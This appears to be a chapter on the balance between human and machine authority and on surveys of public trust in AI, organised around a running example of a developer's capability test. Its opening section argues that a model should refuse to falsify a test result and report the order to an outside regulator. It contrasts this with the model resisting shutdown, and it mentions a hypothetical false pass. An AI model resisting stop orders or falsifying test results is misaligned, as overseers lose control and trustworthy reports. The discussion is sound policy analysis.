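Maggetti builds thought experiments on two events that show how hard it is to balance human and machine authority. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty correctly judged it a false alarm. In 1986 the operators at Chernobyl disabled safety systems during a test, and the reactor exploded. A machine with the power to overrule people might have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but could have caused a far worse one in 1983. Letting a system halt a dangerous operation is usually safer than letting it start one.

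A model that could override people might also resist a stop order, and Microsoft's draft forbids that resistance. But a model can refuse to take part in something and report it without resisting shutdown. Claude Opus 5.5 did roughly this when it reported the faulty test instead of writing code to satisfy it.

This kind of refusal matters most when the person in charge is dishonest. Suppose an executive at the developer in the running example wants to change a failed score to a pass. If engineers run the test, one of them may refuse or go to the regulator. If the executive can give the job to a model that obeys every order, that check disappears. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can be right to distrust even a well-designed system if they have good reason to believe it is used against their interests.

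A model should accept a stop order from any authorized person but refuse an order to falsify a test, and it should have a way to report such an order to someone outside the company. These reports will sometimes be wrong, because the model may mistake an innocent correction for falsification or someone may trick it into making an accusation. A regulator could reasonably treat a report as grounds for rerunning the test, but not for fining the developer.

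## Surveys of public trust in AI

The checks described so far are meant to work whatever the public thinks of AI. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it also wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it.

### The case for building trust

People who refuse to use an AI system get no benefit from it or from the checks that made it safer. A patient with a general distrust of AI, for example, might turn down hospital software that finds tumours radiologists miss. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for whole economies in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. Their survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries was a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which helped fund it. People who trusted AI more also used it more (a correlation of 0.48) and approved of it more (0.70).

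Trust may also help people cooperate with rules. Simpson cited studies linking trust between people to tax compliance, and something similar could hold for AI. A nurse who trusts the regulator is more likely to report a dangerous error, and voters who trust it are less likely to demand a ban on useful systems along with harmful ones.

The Commission's version of the argument is the most attractive because it doesn't depend on blind trust. In this version, the law makes AI safer, people notice, and then they use it. If each step worked, a government could pursue trust and effective checks with the same law.

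The evidence that distrust limits adoption is weaker than the correlations suggest. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66% of people used AI at least every few months, but only 46% were willing to trust it. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of people in the United States had used AI and 35% trusted it at least a fair amount. Many people evidently use tools they don't trust. Using AI may also increase trust, as people come to trust tools that have been useful. Distrust might still be a barrier where mistakes can cause serious harm, as in medicine, but people in 42 of the 47 countries surveyed trusted AI more in healthcare than in the other uses they were asked about.

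### How wording changes the answers

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026. The table shows three.

| Survey | Adults | Negative | In the middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 22–28: more concerned or more excited? | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May 4–11: more harm or more good? | 3,270 | Almost 40% | About half | 9% |
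| Quinnipiac, March 19–23: more harm or more good in daily life? | 1,397 | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey, but by about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Pew's middle option probably explains much of the gap. Gallup and Quinnipiac asked similar questions, but Gallup offered a middle answer. Its positive share was 25 points lower than Quinnipiac's, while its negative share was about 16 points lower. Many Americans who call AI beneficial when there is no middle option seem not to hold that view strongly. The comparison isn't exact, since Quinnipiac asked about daily life and interviewed people by telephone.

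The other two surveys, by Ipsos and the Annenberg Public Policy Center, also found more negative views than positive ones. Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults on October 9–13, and 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society, while 2% called it "extremely good". Together, the surveys show that American opinion of AI leans negative, but no single figure measures how strongly.

The ratio of concerned to excited people in Pew's surveys has risen since 2021, when it was about two to one. Part of the rise may come from a change in wording, because the 2021 question defined AI and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs".

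How pollsters recruit respondents also affects their results. Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, and mentions an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed. People choose to join YouGov's panel, so its figures on trust deserve more caution than the others.

Concern is also different from distrust. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 24–28 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Someone might say "too fast" because they think AI works badly, or because they think it works well enough to take their job. The poll did ask about trust, but in political parties rather than AI, and 39% trusted neither the Democrats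 nor the Republicans to handle AI well.

Even when surveys ask directly about trust, the results depend on how middle answers are counted. Gillespie and colleagues report that 46% of people are willing to trust AI, 58% see it as trustworthy and 72% accept its use. The 46% and 72% aren't directly comparable, so the gap between them is weak evidence that many people accept AI without trusting it. The 72% includes the 39% who chose the middle answer, "moderately", while the 46% leaves out the 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling. If both figures include the middle answers, 65% trust AI and 72% accept it. If both exclude them, more people trust AI than accept it, by 46% to 33%.

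### AI, companies and regulators

A person can trust a chatbot's spelling but not the company that made it or the agency that oversees the company. Several American surveys distinguish between these kinds of trust. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about companies and the government, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about the leaders of AI companies. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of a yearly report on AI, gives a figure for people's trust in their own governments.

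| Whom Americans were asked about | Survey | At least some trust | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI itself | YouGov, February 2026 | 35% | 58% |
| US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 33% | 59% |
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 24% | 74% |
| US government, to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 25% | 67% |
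| Own government, to regulate AI responsibly | Stanford HAI, 2025 | 31% | Not given |

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults on February 17–23 and offered five levels of confidence, with "some" in the middle. Most of the confidence in the table is at this middle level. Only 8% had quite a bit or a great deal of confidence in companies, and 5% had that much in the government. Gillespie and colleagues called their middle option "moderate confidence" and counted it as confidence. By that measure, between 46% and 60% of Americans had confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's interest. A company and its critics could therefore each quote an accurate figure and give very different impressions of public trust.

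Bentley and Gallup found a similar level of trust in business generally. According to Semafor, 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes became less positive this year, especially among young adults, after improving for two years.

Some of what pollsters record as distrust of AI may be distrust of the people who use it. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Better behaviour by the models would do little to reassure the first group.

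Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* gives the same average across 30 countries, and found that 48% trusted that companies using AI would keep their data safe. In Pew's surveys, Americans trust companies slightly more than the government. The share of Americans with no confidence at all in the government as a regulator rose from 21% in August 2024 to 26% in February 2026, while the share with none in companies barely changed.

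Despite low trust, 86% of Americans in the September Quinnipiac University poll supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. This counts against the argument that rules need public trust to win support. People who distrust companies have a reason to want rules for them, and respondents could favour "independent" standards without saying who should write them. The poll didn't measure whether respondents would cooperate with a particular regulator, for example by reporting incidents to it.

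### Whether oversight raises trust

Gillespie and colleagues provide the most evidence for the Commission's theory. People who thought the existing rules were adequate trusted AI much more (a correlation of 0.67). In a statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust combined this belief with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. Its coefficient was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks.

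This link doesn't show that better rules would raise trust. Someone who feels good about AI may approve of the technology, the companies and the rules, so the survey may have measured one attitude several times. Income might also explain some of the link. Among people with high incomes, 69% thought regulation was sufficient, compared with 28% of those with low incomes, and richer respondents reported more benefits from AI.

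In the same survey, 83% of respondents were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, yet 43% thought the existing protections were sufficient. At least a quarter therefore approved of the protections without knowing of any. Awareness was lowest in the Czech Republic, at 5%, although the European Union's AI Act applies there. In Finland, Sweden, Ireland, France and Germany, a third or less considered regulation adequate.

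These figures are discouraging for a policy of building trust through regulation, but they aren't a fair test of the Act because most of its rules did not yet apply when people answered. The figures do suggest that passing a law has little effect on trust by itself, since people have to notice the law before it can reassure them.

Gillespie and colleagues also asked people whether certain safeguards would make them more willing to trust an AI system. The share who agreed was 84% for human intervention to correct or override the system, 84% for laws governing its use, and 74% for assurance by an independent third party, the lowest of all. This ranking is a problem for regulators, because people who oversee AI often fail to correct it, while the reformed audits in Gujarat exposed most violations. The question is also easy to agree with, since few people would say that a safeguard made them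 less willing to trust something.

Experiments avoid some of these problems by giving randomly chosen people different information. In one such experiment, which Aoki ran online in Japan in 2021, having humans in the loop raised people's initial trust in AI that prepares nursing care plans. In 2023, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people about certification labels, which tell the public that an AI system has passed an audit. The labels increased people's trust and willingness to use the systems, especially when the stakes were high.

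Participants in both studies could not know whether the oversight worked, yet people act on their trust. Suppose a city lets 1,000 families choose between a care plan drafted by AI and one drafted by a caseworker. The AI makes a serious mistake in 6% of plans and caseworkers in 4%. At first, half the families choose the AI, and there are 50 serious mistakes. The city then announces that a person reviews every AI plan, and 700 families choose the AI. The total falls to 33 if the reviewer catches half of the AI's mistakes, but rises to 54 if the reviewer signs every plan unread. Trust increases by the same amount in both cases, so a city that judged the policy by a survey would consider it a success even if mistakes had increased.

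A defender of building trust could point out that the result depends on the AI making more mistakes than the caseworkers. If it made mistakes in only 2% of plans, even an empty announcement would reduce the total from 30 to 26. But the city could then have published the error rates, which would give families an honest reason to choose the AI. If families later learned that nobody had read the plans, they would also have reason to doubt the city's next assurance, even if it were true.

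### Distrust as a sign of missing authority

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, doubt that the public should be thought of as adopters of AI. Most people never decide to adopt it. A bank, for example, may use AI to assess their loan application without their knowledge. Because they are subject to AI rather than users of it, they can't discipline companies by taking their business elsewhere.

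In a common account of trust, people form a belief about someone's ability, benevolence and integrity, decide to accept the risk of relying on them, and then act. Knowles and Richards argue that the public faces an obstacle at each stage with AI. Ordinary people lack the expertise to judge one AI system, let alone all those that affect them. They can't weigh risks they don't understand, and they seldom have a choice about relying on AI.

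In other fields, people who can't judge expertise themselves trust a system of rules. A patient can't test a doctor's knowledge of anatomy but recognises the white coat and assumes that somebody controls who may wear it. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards argue that such a system needs signals that people can interpret, norms that it visibly enforces, and officials who have enough power to act and are themselves subject to checks. They think AI lacks most of this. They see public distrust as a reasonable response to the lack of outside authority, and they argue that explaining how the models work would not cure it. They propose regulation that the public can see working, supported by documentation that outside auditors can examine.

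This is close to Sztompka's claim that accountability makes trust a safer bet, and it explains why people might use AI, distrust its makers and want independent standards at the same time. But it probably explains only part of the distrust. Semafor reports that nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. An audit could show that a system is safe and accurate, but those qualities might only make it better able to replace the workers who fear it.

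The proposal also depends on a regulator that people find credible, and two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence in theirs. A new regulator would have to earn a reputation by enforcing the rules publicly, though news of violations might at first lower trust in AI. Distrust also has more power than Knowles and Richards suggest, because people who can't refuse an AI system can still vote for politicians who will regulate it.

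### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued against aiming for more trust in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC and again in a 2013 TED talk. In her view, more trust is an improvement only if it goes to people who deserve it. She would aim instead for more trustworthiness, and for people to place or refuse trust intelligently, by judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter.

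O'Neill doesn't think every kind of monitoring helps people make such judgments. She criticised the targets and audits that spread through British public services because she thought they distorted professionals' work and could make people more suspicious. The easy goals that the American nursing home set in its care plans are the sort of result she feared. Her objection applies most strongly to checks that measure paperwork and less to a second capability test, which measures the danger itself.

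People also need evidence they can use, and O'Neill thinks making oneself vulnerable is one way to provide it. Her example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop loses money if its socks are bad, so the offer gives customers some evidence of their quality. Anthropic did something similar when it gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis, because METR could then embarrass it. A developer risks much less by merely advertising its commitment to safety.

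In O'Neill's view, the percentage of people who trust AI is not a useful target. Suppose that half of the AI systems in each of two countries are safe. People in the first country trust only the safe systems, while people in the second trust only the unsafe ones. A survey of trust in each system would show 50% in both countries. A campaign that raised the figure to 60% would make things worse in the first country, because the only systems left to trust there are unsafe.

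Survey questions about particular tasks come closer to what O'Neill wants. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, added a question to its 2025 trust survey about how likely government agencies using AI are to meet six expectations, such as cutting costs and protecting personal information. Most respondents were sceptical. A government can use the answers to decide which worry to address first, but not to judge whether that worry is justified.

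Questions about what people do can reveal misplaced trust that questions about attitudes miss. Gillespie and colleagues found that two in three employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Yet 54% of people in the same survey were wary of trusting AI. Some of them may still trust it too much in practice.

To find out whether trust is deserved, researchers would have to compare people's answers with an independent measurement. For example, they could ask people how often a chatbot's medical advice is right and then have doctors check a sample of it. Respondents have no basis for judging the capability test in the running example. If the developer reported a false pass and nobody discovered it, a poll the following week would give the same results as if the model had passed.
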